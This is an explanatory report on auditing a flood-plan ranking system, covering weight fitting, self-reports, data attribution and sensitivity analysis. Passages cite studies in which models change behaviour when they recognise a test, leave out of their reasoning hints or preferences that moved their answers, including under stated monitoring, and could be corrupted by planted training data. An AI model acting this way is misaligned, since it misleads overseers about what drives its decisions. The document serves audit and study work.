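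Researchers have estimated hidden weights from few choices under good conditions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, estimated five weights from 50 choices by a language model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, needed only 16 choices because they recorded the probability the model gave to each option. A 98% preference carries more information than a 52% one, but a reviewer who sees only the final ranking can't tell them apart.

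Repeating one question measures only how much the answers to that wording vary. Language models' choices also depend partly on the order of the options, so *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) presents every pair in both orders. Its 32 qualities form 496 pairs, which required 31,744 responses across two orders, eight configurations and four models. A plan with five criteria needs far fewer responses, but the reviewer should still swap the order, and can add a constant to D to account for any preference for the plan listed first.

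Criterion weights are harder to recover from the system's past rankings than from purpose-written pairs, because criteria on real shortlists tend to conflict. Speed and safety conflict among the flood plans, for example, so a preference for fast plans looks almost the same as an aversion to safe ones. A logistic fit can move weight from one feature to another that is closely correlated with it, a risk described in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026). Past rankings may still be the only option if the system ranks only plans it has generated itself. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) avoids the problem by randomising the attributes of invented job candidates, so that each fitted weight measures the effect of changing one attribute. A candidate whose skills were far from those required lost 0.7 points, and one with closely related skills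 lost 0.3.

Given enough data, weights fitted to a system's choices can be very stable. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 language models that judge which of two answers is better, using 50,013 pairs of answers and 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. Weights fitted to separate halves of each judge's data agreed closely, with reliabilities from 0.91 to 0.99. However, the weighted sums predicted only about 82% of the judges' choices. The rest may be partly noise and partly a pattern that no weighted sum can express.

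### What a weighted sum misses

Suppose the flood system used the same three weights but also rejected any plan with a safety score below 5. If all the test plans scored 5 or more for safety, the fit would return 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predict every test correctly. But it would wrongly predict that A beats B, because the system would reject A for its safety score of 4.

One criterion can also change the importance of another. Speed might matter much more when the water is three hours away than when it is thirty hours away. Slovic (1969) had two stockbrokers rate the growth prospects of stocks using 11 factors, and found that both relied substantially on such interactions between factors, so a single weight for each factor would have misdescribed their judgments.

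Linear weights can fit a system's choices well overall and still miss a safety threshold. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) fitted linear weights to five language models' decisions on consumer loans. In more than 90% of pairs of one approved and one rejected applicant, the fitted weights gave the approved applicant the higher score. A safety threshold that affects one plan in fifty would hardly change that figure, though it might decide the ranking during the flood.

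The reviewer can leave some pairs out of the fit, including pairs with extreme scores, and then see where the model fails to predict the system's choices. Failures scattered across the pairs suggest noise. If they cluster where safety is below 5, the system probably has a threshold there, and the reviewer needs a model that includes a veto.

### When the system treats tests differently

Testing with pairs would fail on a system that rescales the scores on each list from 0 to 1. With only two plans on the list, the better one on each criterion gets 1 and the other gets 0, whether they differ by one point or by five. A and B would tie at 0.50 each, although A wins when C is also on the list. If the answer never changes with the size of a difference, the system may be rescaling this way. The reviewer can avoid the problem by adding the same two dummy plans to every test, one with 0 on every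 criterion and one with 10, which fixes the ends of the scales.

Language models raise a harder problem, because they may recognise a test. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites research showing that models often notice an evaluation and can change their behaviour accordingly. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, warns that high rates of this awareness make its results harder to interpret. Two invented plans of three numbers each look nothing like a real planning request. A reviewer gets closer to normal use by changing one figure in a real request and leaving the rest alone. Even then, the recovered weights describe the system's behaviour only on the cases the reviewer tried.

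### Low weight or distrust of the data?

Even with a perfect fit, an auditor cannot separate the weight a system gives to speed from any discount it applies to the speed data. A system that treats the data as unreliable might count only a share t of each reported difference in speed. Speed then contributes speed weight × t × speed difference to D, so the auditor can recover only the product of the weight and t from the choices.

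| | Speed weight | Safety weight | Economy weight | Share of speed difference accepted (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| System 2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

System 2 gives speed two thirds of the weight, but halving the speed differences makes its effective weights 0.33, 0.20 and 0.13. These are in the same proportions as System 1's weights, so the two systems rank every pair of plans the same way. Testing more pairs of the same kind won't distinguish the systems.

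The distinction matters because System 1's speed weight is a value judgement, while System 2's discount is a checkable claim about the data. An office that mistook System 2 for System 1 might raise the speed weight to correct an apparent lack of urgency, and so give more influence to data that the system was right to discount.

The reviewer could tell them apart by changing the reliability of the data while keeping the scores the same, for example by stating that the speed figures in a new set of pairs come from a full rehearsal. If both systems accepted those figures completely, the fitted speed weight would stay at 0.5 for System 1 and rise to 0.67 for System 2. But a language model might respond to the word "rehearsal" in some other way, so direct tests of the data sources give firmer evidence.

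Another way is to ask about each criterion separately. Cao and colleagues asked their judges which answer was better overall and which was clearer or more detailed. When two judges picked different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, which suggests that many of their disagreements came from different priorities. But agreement fell to between 64% and 68% for factual accuracy, quality of strategy and correctness of the final answer, so the judges must also have read the answers differently. In the flood case, the reviewer could ask the system how many hours each plan would take. If its estimates are much closer together than the figures it received, it is probably discounting those figures.

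Weller and Barkett found a similar ambiguity when they fitted weights to a German bank's historical loan decisions and gave those weights to the language models as guidance. The models moved towards the bank's weighting of checking accounts, loan duration and loan size, but not towards its reliance on sex, marital status and foreign-worker status. Weller and Barkett say they can't yet tell whether the models resisted a discriminatory policy or are poor at adopting any policy they are given.

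### Can the system report its own weights?

Asking the system for its weights would be much quicker than inferring them from its choices, but its answers may be inaccurate. Psychologists have long compared people's stated weights with weights fitted to their decisions. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making*, from 1979, found that fitted weights reproduced people's judgements better than stated ones. This comparison favours the fitted weights, since they are derived from the judgements.

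More recent results suggest that people know their own weights better than earlier research indicated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had Americans make 100 choices each between homes to rent, or between films, described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The average correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which made their task easier because they just had to name it. Without them, the averages for homes were 0.75 and 0.82. Only 40% of participants across the studies chose by a full weighted sum. Much of the earlier research had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people look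 less self-aware than they were.

Plunkett and colleagues ran a comparable test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They used 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth buying a flat. They gave each character random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character but did not give them the weights. Weights fitted to the models' new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well.

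Plunkett and colleagues asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't look back at their choices or guess the weights from common sense, since a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models before training. The self-reports were therefore informative, but a correlation of 0.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation in the weights.

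Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. Those are close to the human figures, though the comparison is rough because the human averages include many people who used a single attribute. The training also requires correct weights, so a reviewer who wanted to train a plan recommender this way would first have to recover some of its weights from its choices.

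Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family and found that the models learned to choose according to the intended weights long before they could report their own weights accurately. In an early version of their main 32-billion-parameter model, the weights fitted to its choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its self-reports correlated with those fitted weights at only about 0.25. After three times as much training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose just as well, but their reports never became as accurate, and the reports of two of them ended up negatively correlated with their behaviour. A recommender could therefore rank plans by a consistent set of weights and still report the wrong ones when asked.

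They also looked inside the models for a sign that a report is accurate. In models that reported accurately, the parts of the network that drove the choices overlapped more with those that drove the reports than in the others, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08. But individual scores varied so much that a low score is weak evidence about any single model, and a reviewer usually has only one to assess.

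Researchers dispute whether any of this counts as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model must represent its own internal states as well as give accurate reports, and that current experiments don't establish such representation. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their training may simply have taught the models a description along with the preference. For an audit, the report's accuracy matters more than how the model produces it, but a stored description might not change when something else in the system does.

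How the reviewer asks also matters. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave with how they did behave, in tests of conduct such as flattering the user. Direct self-reports had an average correlation of 0.04 with behaviour. Asking which of two situations would be more likely to bring out the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22, which is still poor. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) avoids asking a model for a list of numerical weights, because earlier research found such ratings inconsistent. Instead, it asks which of two criteria is more important, repeats the question with their order reversed, and treats them as equal if the answers conflict. This should make the stated weights more consistent, but the reviewer still has to compare them with the system's choices.

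Weller and Barkett made that comparison for the loan decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. But the fitted weights showed that the models, on average, relied on it slightly less than the bank had, and that Claude's reliance fell sharply when it was given the bank's policy. A reviewer who read only the labels would have misjudged what drove the decisions.

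### Does the written reasoning name what moved the answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not reveal their real priorities. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did so with 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and 498 multiple-choice questions. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. When the hint was the user's own opinion, the average was 53.9%.

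A model's final explanation is a worse guide to what influenced its answer than the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. In another 11.8%, it appeared in neither. These counts rely on keywords, so they may include cases where the reasoning mentions the hint but not its influence. Many planning tools would show a reviewer only the final explanation.

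*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer, without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point about what the hint tests measure, since a person can also make a sound argument without saying who suggested the conclusion. But a reviewer auditing weights still needs to know about the hint, because it may explain why speed counted for so much.

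Whether a model's reasoning discloses the influence of a user's preference also depends on how the model learned of it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models signs of a user's preferences, such as political leanings, before asking about matters like a vote on resettling refugees. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool that fetched emails or notes. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to record the decision to follow it in their reasoning if the information had come through the tool. They were also less likely to record it if they had to infer the preference from raw documents. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. A plan recommender that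 reads reports and messages through tools may therefore infer from old emails that the commander likes fast plans, and favor such plans without mentioning the preference in its reasoning.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such unmentioned influences in seven models' hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They used a language model to suggest features of an application that might matter, then changed each one while trying to keep everything else the same. Adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When the change reversed a decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the first and as outweighed by the applicant's strengths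 in the second.

Fitting weights to speed, safety and economy would never reveal this kind of influence. A reviewer of the flood plans could use the same method by changing only the name of the district a plan evacuates first and checking whether the ranking changes.

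## Which data produced the ranking, and did they deserve their weight?

### Removing one source at a time

To find out which data a ranking depends on, a reviewer can remove one source and run the system again, keeping the plans and criterion weights fixed. Plan A's speed score of 9 combines the traffic model's 10 and the evacuation records' 5. If the two sources agree about the other plans, B scores 5 for speed and C scores 6 whichever source is removed.

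| Sources used | A's speed score | A's total | B's total | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | 6.9 | 6.3 | A |
| Traffic model only | 10 | 7.4 | 6.3 | A |
| Records only | 5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | B |

A wins only because of the traffic model. If the traffic model has a data weight of w, A's total is 4.9 + 2.5w, which exceeds 6.3 only when w is above 0.56. The reviewer only has to judge whether the evidence supports a weight above 0.56.

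Removing sources one at a time can miss the influence of a source that has a duplicate. Suppose the road agency's forecast repeats the traffic model's 10, and the system gives each of them a weight of 0.4 and the records 0.2. If the reviewer removes either one and the system rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, A still wins with about 6.6 points. B wins only if the reviewer removes both, so the reviewer should also try removing sources that might share an origin as a group.

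After the removal, a language model doing the ranking may guess the missing figure or find it quoted in another document. The reviewer should check which speed estimate the model used, and should repeat each run several times because the answers vary.

### What would justify a data weight?

Removing a source shows how much the ranking depends on it, but that dependence isn't a problem if the source is good. Suppose the office compares each source's past predictions with what happened and finds that the traffic model's speed scores are typically off by 2 points and the records' scores by 1 point.

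If neither source leans high or low, and their errors are independent, the squared error of the combined score averages w² × 2² + (1 − w)² × 1². This is smallest when each source's weight is proportional to the inverse of its squared typical error:

traffic model: 1/2² = 0.25, and 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2

records: 1/1² = 1, and 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

The corrected weights are the reverse of the system's. They lower A's speed score to 6 and its total to 5.4, so B wins. They also reduce the combined score's typical error from 1.6 points to about 0.9. The office would have done better to ignore the traffic model than to use the system's weights, since the records alone are typically wrong by only 1 point.

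A wins only if the traffic model's typical error is less than about 0.89 times the records' error, which would justify giving the model a weight above 0.56. If an office has only five past evacuations to learn from, its estimate of each error is uncertain by about a third. The traffic model could therefore deserve that much weight, though this is unlikely.

The two sources also differ by 5 points on plan A, although typical errors of 2 and 1 should produce a gap of about 2.2. If the errors follow a normal curve, a gap of at least 5 would occur about once in 40 cases. Perhaps plan A uses a road that opened after the last evacuation, or the traffic model assumes that the road stays dry. Finding the cause would be better than averaging the two figures.

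The calculation goes wrong when sources copy one another. If five agencies republish the traffic model's figure and the office counts all six as independent sources, each with a typical error of 2 points, their combined weight is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. That is enough to put A back in first place, although the copies add no new information.

Partial copying matters too. If the developers tuned the traffic model on the same evacuation records, the two sources will tend to be wrong together. With a correlation of r between their errors, the best weight for the traffic model becomes:

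w = (1 − 2r) / (5 − 4r)

This gives the same 0.2 as before when r = 0, and it gives 0 when r = 0.5 because the traffic model then adds nothing useful to the records.

Past errors also become a less reliable guide when conditions change. If the town has built a bypass since its last evacuation, the records might now be wrong by 3 points instead of 1. The traffic model's weight should then be 9/13, or 0.69, and A would win. Nobody can measure the new error before the next evacuation, so someone has to judge how far the old one still applies. It helps to know that the order changes only if the records' error exceeds about 2.3 points, assuming the traffic model's error stays at 2.

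### Tracing a preference to training data

A reviewer can't switch off data that a model has already learned from. They could delete an example, retrain the model and compare the results, but testing every example this way would take a separate training run for each. Researchers have developed three approaches that take less computation or are more thorough, known collectively as training data attribution.

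An influence function estimates the effect of deleting an example without retraining. The usual formula is:

influence of example z on answer q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient for the example z, which describes how small changes to the model's internal numbers would affect its error on z, and g(q) is the corresponding gradient for the answer under investigation. The Hessian, H, describes how the average training error curves around the finished model. Roughly, an example scores highly if learning from it pushed the model in a direction that also made the answer more likely.

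The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the error, which neural networks rarely reach. H is also far too large to invert for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested whether the resulting scores identify the right data. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained them again without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern. To test the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for instance, they removed the sentences that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. For the cases that only the model trained on all the data got right, they checked whether three influence methods ranked the removed sentences among the ten most influential.

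For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten sentences were of the right kind. For facts, the best figures were 35% on one collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia. Most of the other sentences were loosely relevant. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France. An auditor looking for the document behind a preference would often find a document on the same subject that doesn't contain the claim.

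The retrained models also showed that deletion can be hard to interpret. Without the fact-bearing sentences, the Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supports fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model still got some facts right, presumably through indirect evidence, and got others right only after the deletion. For example, a model could correctly name Prague as the Czech capital once Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

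Another approach is to train many models on random subsets of the data and estimate how much each example's presence changes the output. Researchers also use such models to check methods that need less compute. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the standard test, which measures how well attribution scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets. Retraining is much closer to a real experiment than an influence function is, but every observation requires a full training run.

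Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a source's effect over all the combinations of other sources it could join. Duplicate sources therefore split the credit, whereas removing them one at a time would give neither any. In the flood system, without any speed data, A trails B by 1.4 points on safety and economy. Adding only the records leaves that gap unchanged, adding only the traffic model puts A ahead by 1.1, and adding both puts A ahead by 0.6. So the traffic model adds 2.5 points to A's margin if it comes first and 2.0 if it comes after the records, for an average of 2.25. The records add nothing if they come first and subtract 0.5 if they come after the traffic model, for an average of −0.25. The two values sum to 2.0, the whole change in A's margin from −1.4 to 0.6.

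Testing every combination of ten sources would take 1,024 runs, which is feasible when the reviewer only has to rerun a finished system. With training data, each combination requires training a new model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls this infeasible for even moderately sized models and cites research that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks.

More recent work has not removed these problems. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. Newer methods that follow the training process step by step may predict these effects more accurately, but Sindlinger and colleagues left them out because they scale poorly to many questions.

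Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want. A supplier that uses attribution to show that a recommender learned from sound data should therefore disclose every method it tried. An auditor can reasonably use attribution scores to decide which training documents to read first, but the scores are weak evidence that a particular document caused a preference.

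### How language models weigh the documents in front of them

Documents in a prompt are much easier to study, because a researcher can change one detail and run the model again. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) used this method on web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. The models of the time mostly gave the answer from the page that looked more relevant to the question. Adding a line stating the question the text addressed made a page considerably more convincing to the models, while adding scientific references had little effect or made it less convincing.

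Later experiments have separated reliability from the other features of a source. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented cases in which two sources contradicted each other. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. They asked each model which source had the better record. In a separate request, they asked it to decide between the two claims, then swapped the track records and asked again. A model that relied entirely on the records would change its choice every time, giving an effect of 100 percentage points.

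| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of event time (points) | Effect of order in the prompt (points, either direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

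All five models could identify which source had the better track record, but they differed enormously in how much they used that information. The sources differed in no other way in this test, so the models had no good reason to ignore the track records. A flood planner built on Qwen3.8-27B might correctly report that the evacuation records are more reliable and still rank the plans by the traffic model. To find out whether it does, the reviewer has to swap the stated track records and see whether the ranking changes.

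A model may adjust for a source's reliability but by the wrong amount. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models' responses to hints on four-option questions. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, then by Bayes' rule its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 3r / (1 − r). A hint from a source that is right 25% of the time should change nothing, and one from a source that is always wrong should rule its answer out. The two models given this test assigned the suggested answer substantially more probability in both cases. A hint from the user's dog also had nearly the same effect as one from a friend.

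By contrast, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models follow a source more often as its stated accuracy rises. The two results are compatible, since a model can give better sources more weight and still give bad ones too much.

**Source labels.** An AI agent can give more weight to a document's source than to its content. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI agents that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. It first measured which websites each agent preferred among results that met the same requirements. It then examined pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement and the agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the agent avoided, the typical agent chose the worse one 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites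 were reversed. Swapping the displayed web addresses without changing the descriptions also shifted the agents' choices by up to 65 percentage points.

Training can create such a preference. Song and colleagues trained three small models on choices between products from invented shops, with one shop offering the better product in 80% of the pairs. Afterwards, the models used that shop's name as a substitute for checking the product, choosing its product 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good.

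Models' preferences among sources often don't match the sources' reliability. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for a number, such as a country's ratio of pupils to teachers, then told them what figure a named news outlet had given. Over about 670,000 trials, the models were close to chance at changing their answers more for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting corrections that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones. The newest models tested were from the GPT-5 generation, so current models may differ.

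**Repetition.** In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models contradictory facts about fictional people, buildings and events. Most of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But showing the same social media user's claim twice reversed the preference for the government's version. When the claim appeared once, attributed to two users, the models mostly kept to the government's version, so repeating the text had more influence than adding a second source. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough.

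Some models are less affected by repeated reports. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 points, while using a second report based on separate evidence changed them by 58.7 points. The reviewer can run the same test by pasting in one of the flood system's reports twice.

How software divides a document can have a similar effect. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words of evidence from one document to four small models, either as one record or as four. The wording and order stayed the same, but splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. An office could therefore give a long report extra weight just by choosing software that cuts documents into smaller pieces.

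**Order and style.** Models differ in whether they favour earlier or later sources. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), Llama models favoured earlier sources and GPT-4o often favoured the last one. Style matters more than the 2024 results suggested, at least when it takes the form of an argument. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that grade answers. Attaching a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made them about 13 percentage points less likely to reject it, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna became more likely to reject it.

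The experiment closest to the flood case is by Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*. They gave seven small open-weight models a series of observations and asked whether a risk would be high or low at the next step. The models were very accurate with the observations alone. Carletti and colleagues then added a forecast from an outside tool that had supposedly analysed the same observations. The forecast was always wrong, but several models followed it, and some had almost no correct answers when the observations came first in the prompt. The test is harsh, since the models had no indication that the tool was bad. But the forecast added no new observations, so they had little reason to favour it over the ones they already had. A model that treats forecasts this way would give the traffic model a high data weight regardless of the records.

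Instructions can sometimes correct the weighting. Zhang and colleagues gave two Qwen models an organised list of the evidence, including each source's track record, and then added a general rule for weighing it. The rule increased the effect of swapping the track records by 39 and 47 points, to about 65 in both models. But a smaller Qwen model hardly responded to the records with or without the rule. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also found that simple prompts often fail to override a preference for particular sources. An office that adds such a rule should repeat the swap test afterwards to check that the rule worked.

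### Stale, missing and planted data

Old data can accurately describe a situation that no longer exists. Models often respond strongly to dates, as GPT-6 Sol did in the table above. Carletti and colleagues found that their models followed dates more consistently than statements about reliability. This helps only if the date shows when the data were collected. A report published this morning may contain a road survey from 2019, and a model that favours recent documents would then favour the old survey.

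Missing data are harder to notice, because removing sources from a system can't show the effect of one it never had. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examines how AI could help the US military resupply artillery units and schedule air missions. It concludes that the main obstacle is access to data, much of which exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. If a system ranked resupply plans without those files, its ranking would depend on whatever data the units happened to have put online.

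A language model may also fill a gap in the data with an assumption. When a product listing left out the price, some of the agents that Song and colleagues studied reasoned that a preferred shop usually has low prices. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced the preference for that shop in all five models tested. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference. In the flood case, the reviewer should therefore look for scores not based on any data, and compare the sources the system received with a list of those it should have received.

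Someone may also plant false data. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) discusses this risk for military systems that rank courses of action for commanders. An adversary could corrupt the training data or feed the system misleading inputs during an operation, such as false sensor readings. The reviewer can test a suspicious input by removing it and running the system again. Corrupted training data are much harder to find because the model may behave normally until a particular condition occurs.

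A false input that looks plausible can change a close ranking. Each point from the traffic model adds 0.4 points to A's total, so a reading of 8.4 instead of 10 is enough to put B first. Checking for implausible values would probably not catch that.

To detect these problems, the reviewer needs a record of where each figure came from and when, usually called its provenance. For the flood system, it might look like this:

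| | Traffic model | Records of past evacuations |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced it | Road agency | Police and fire service |
| What it describes | Road network in 2019 | Evacuations between 1998 and 2016 |
| When the system received it | This morning | Last year |
| What it draws on | Road survey, plus the 2007 and 2016 evacuations | Logs written at the time |
| Where its errors were measured | Dry roads at rush hour | The same town, before the bypass |
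| Changes since receipt | None | Two entries deleted, no reason given |

The table undermines both data weights. The traffic model isn't independent of the records, because its developers used two of the same evacuations. Its error of 2 points was measured on dry roads, so it might be much larger in a flood. The records predate the bypass, and someone has deleted two entries. If those were failed evacuations, the remaining records would make every plan look better than it should.

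Liu and colleagues point out that two reports could have the same wording whether their authors made separate observations or copied one source, so no method that reads only the text can always tell the difference. People or systems therefore have to record each report's origin when the data arrive. Software can then group reports with the same origin before the model reads them, and limit how much each group counts. But grouping reports incorrectly can make evidence count too little. When Liu and colleagues merged four separate sources into one record, the evidence lost 9 to 32 percentage points of influence.

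A provenance record can also be wrong or forged. A digital signature can show who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents were true.

Even a good provenance record is useful only if it affects the ranking. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the choice between conflicting sources as an open research problem, and proposes varying a document's date and origin while keeping the possible answers the same. The reviewer of the flood plans could submit the same traffic forecast three times, describing it first as based on this year's roads, then on the roads in 2019, and finally as a copy of a report already in the file. If A's speed score is 9 each time, the provenance record is not affecting the score.

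## Does the preferred plan stay first when the weights change?

A reviewer who has the plans' scores can recalculate the ranking under any weights, without access to the system that produced it. Analysts call this sensitivity analysis. It shows how much the recommendation depends on the weights, but it can't show which weights are right.

### Changing one weight

The simplest version changes one criterion weight and keeps the others in proportion, so that they still add up to 1. In the flood case, the hidden weights are 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for economy. If the speed weight becomes s, safety gets 0.6 × (1 − s) and economy gets 0.4 × (1 − s). Plan A scores 4 points more than B for speed, 4 fewer for safety and 1 fewer for economy, so:

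A's lead = 4s − 4 × 0.6 × (1 − s) − 0.4 × (1 − s) = 6.8s − 2.8

The lead is zero when s = 2.8 / 6.8 = 0.412, the break-even weight for speed. A ranks first above it and B below it. The same calculation gives 0.391 for safety and 0.5 for economy, and A loses if either weight rises past its break-even value. Safety would have to gain only 0.09, compared with 0.3 for economy, so a dispute over the safety weight is much more likely to change the ranking.

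The office now only has to decide whether the right weight for speed is above 0.412, which is easier than deciding whether it is 0.5. Equal weights put speed below that threshold, and B then ranks first by 6.67 to 6.33.

A break-even weight also depends on where the removed weight goes. B overtakes A when the weight on speed falls to 0.425 if all the removed weight goes to safety, but only at 0.38 if it all goes to economy. A reviewer who receives a single break-even figure should therefore ask how the other weights changed.

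With only two plans in contention, the reviewer can avoid this problem by writing the condition for all three weights at once. A beats B when:

speed weight − safety weight > economy weight / 4

So A cannot win if safety counts at least as much as speed. An emergency chief who knows what a point on each scale means could probably say whether safety counts that much without choosing numerical weights.

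### Changing all the weights together

A more thorough test considers every possible weighting and asks what share of them puts each plan first. This is the plan's rank share.

All the possible weightings of three criteria form a triangle. At each corner one criterion has all the weight, and at the centre all three have equal weight. The weightings under which A and B tie form a straight line across the triangle. If safety has no weight, they tie when speed has 0.2 and economy has 0.8. If economy has no weight, they tie when speed and safety have 0.5 each. The line cuts off the speed corner, meeting one side 0.8 of the way along from that corner and the other side 0.5 of the way along. The piece it cuts off has 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the triangle's area.

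If every weighting is equally likely, A's rank share is 40% and B's is 60%. C's is zero because at least one of the other two beats it under every weighting.

Suppose the reviewers can't agree on exact weights but agree that speed matters at least as much as safety, and safety at least as much as economy. The weightings that fit this order form a smaller triangle. Its corners are all the weight on speed, half each on speed and safety, and equal weight on all three. A leads by 4 points at the first corner, ties at the second and trails by 1/3 of a point at the third. The tie line runs from the second corner to the opposite side, which it meets 4 / (4 + 1/3) = 12/13 of the way from the speed corner. A's rank share is therefore 12/13, or about 92%.

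This approach is called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, and the share of weightings that rank a plan first is called its first-rank acceptability. With more criteria, the regions are impossible to draw, so software picks weightings at random and counts how often each plan ranks first. A thousand random weightings would estimate A's 40% to within about three percentage points, and ten thousand to within about one.

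The calculation uses only the scores, so it works even if the reviewer never learns the hidden weights. The reviewer can also use it to see which priorities favour each plan. The weightings that favour A average 0.57 for speed, 0.17 for safety and 0.27 for economy, while those that favour B average 0.18, 0.44 and 0.38.

A's rank share of 40% is the share of weightings that put A first, not the probability that A is the best plan. If the chief's priorities really are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A is the better plan on these scores, even though most other weightings favour B. The rank share also counts a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 4, so it helps to look at the largest possible loss as well. Under the order the reviewers agreed on, choosing A loses at most 0.33 points if the true weights favour B, while choosing B could lose as much as 4.

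### The range of weights is a judgement too

A's rank share went from 40% to 92% without any change in the plans or their scores. Other ranges give other answers.

| Weightings considered | A's rank share |
|---|---|
| Each hidden weight raised or lowered by up to 20% | 99.7% |
| Speed at least as important as safety, safety at least as important as economy | 92% |
| Each hidden weight raised or lowered by up to 50% | 79% |
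| All weightings | 40% |
| Safety at least as important as speed | 0% |

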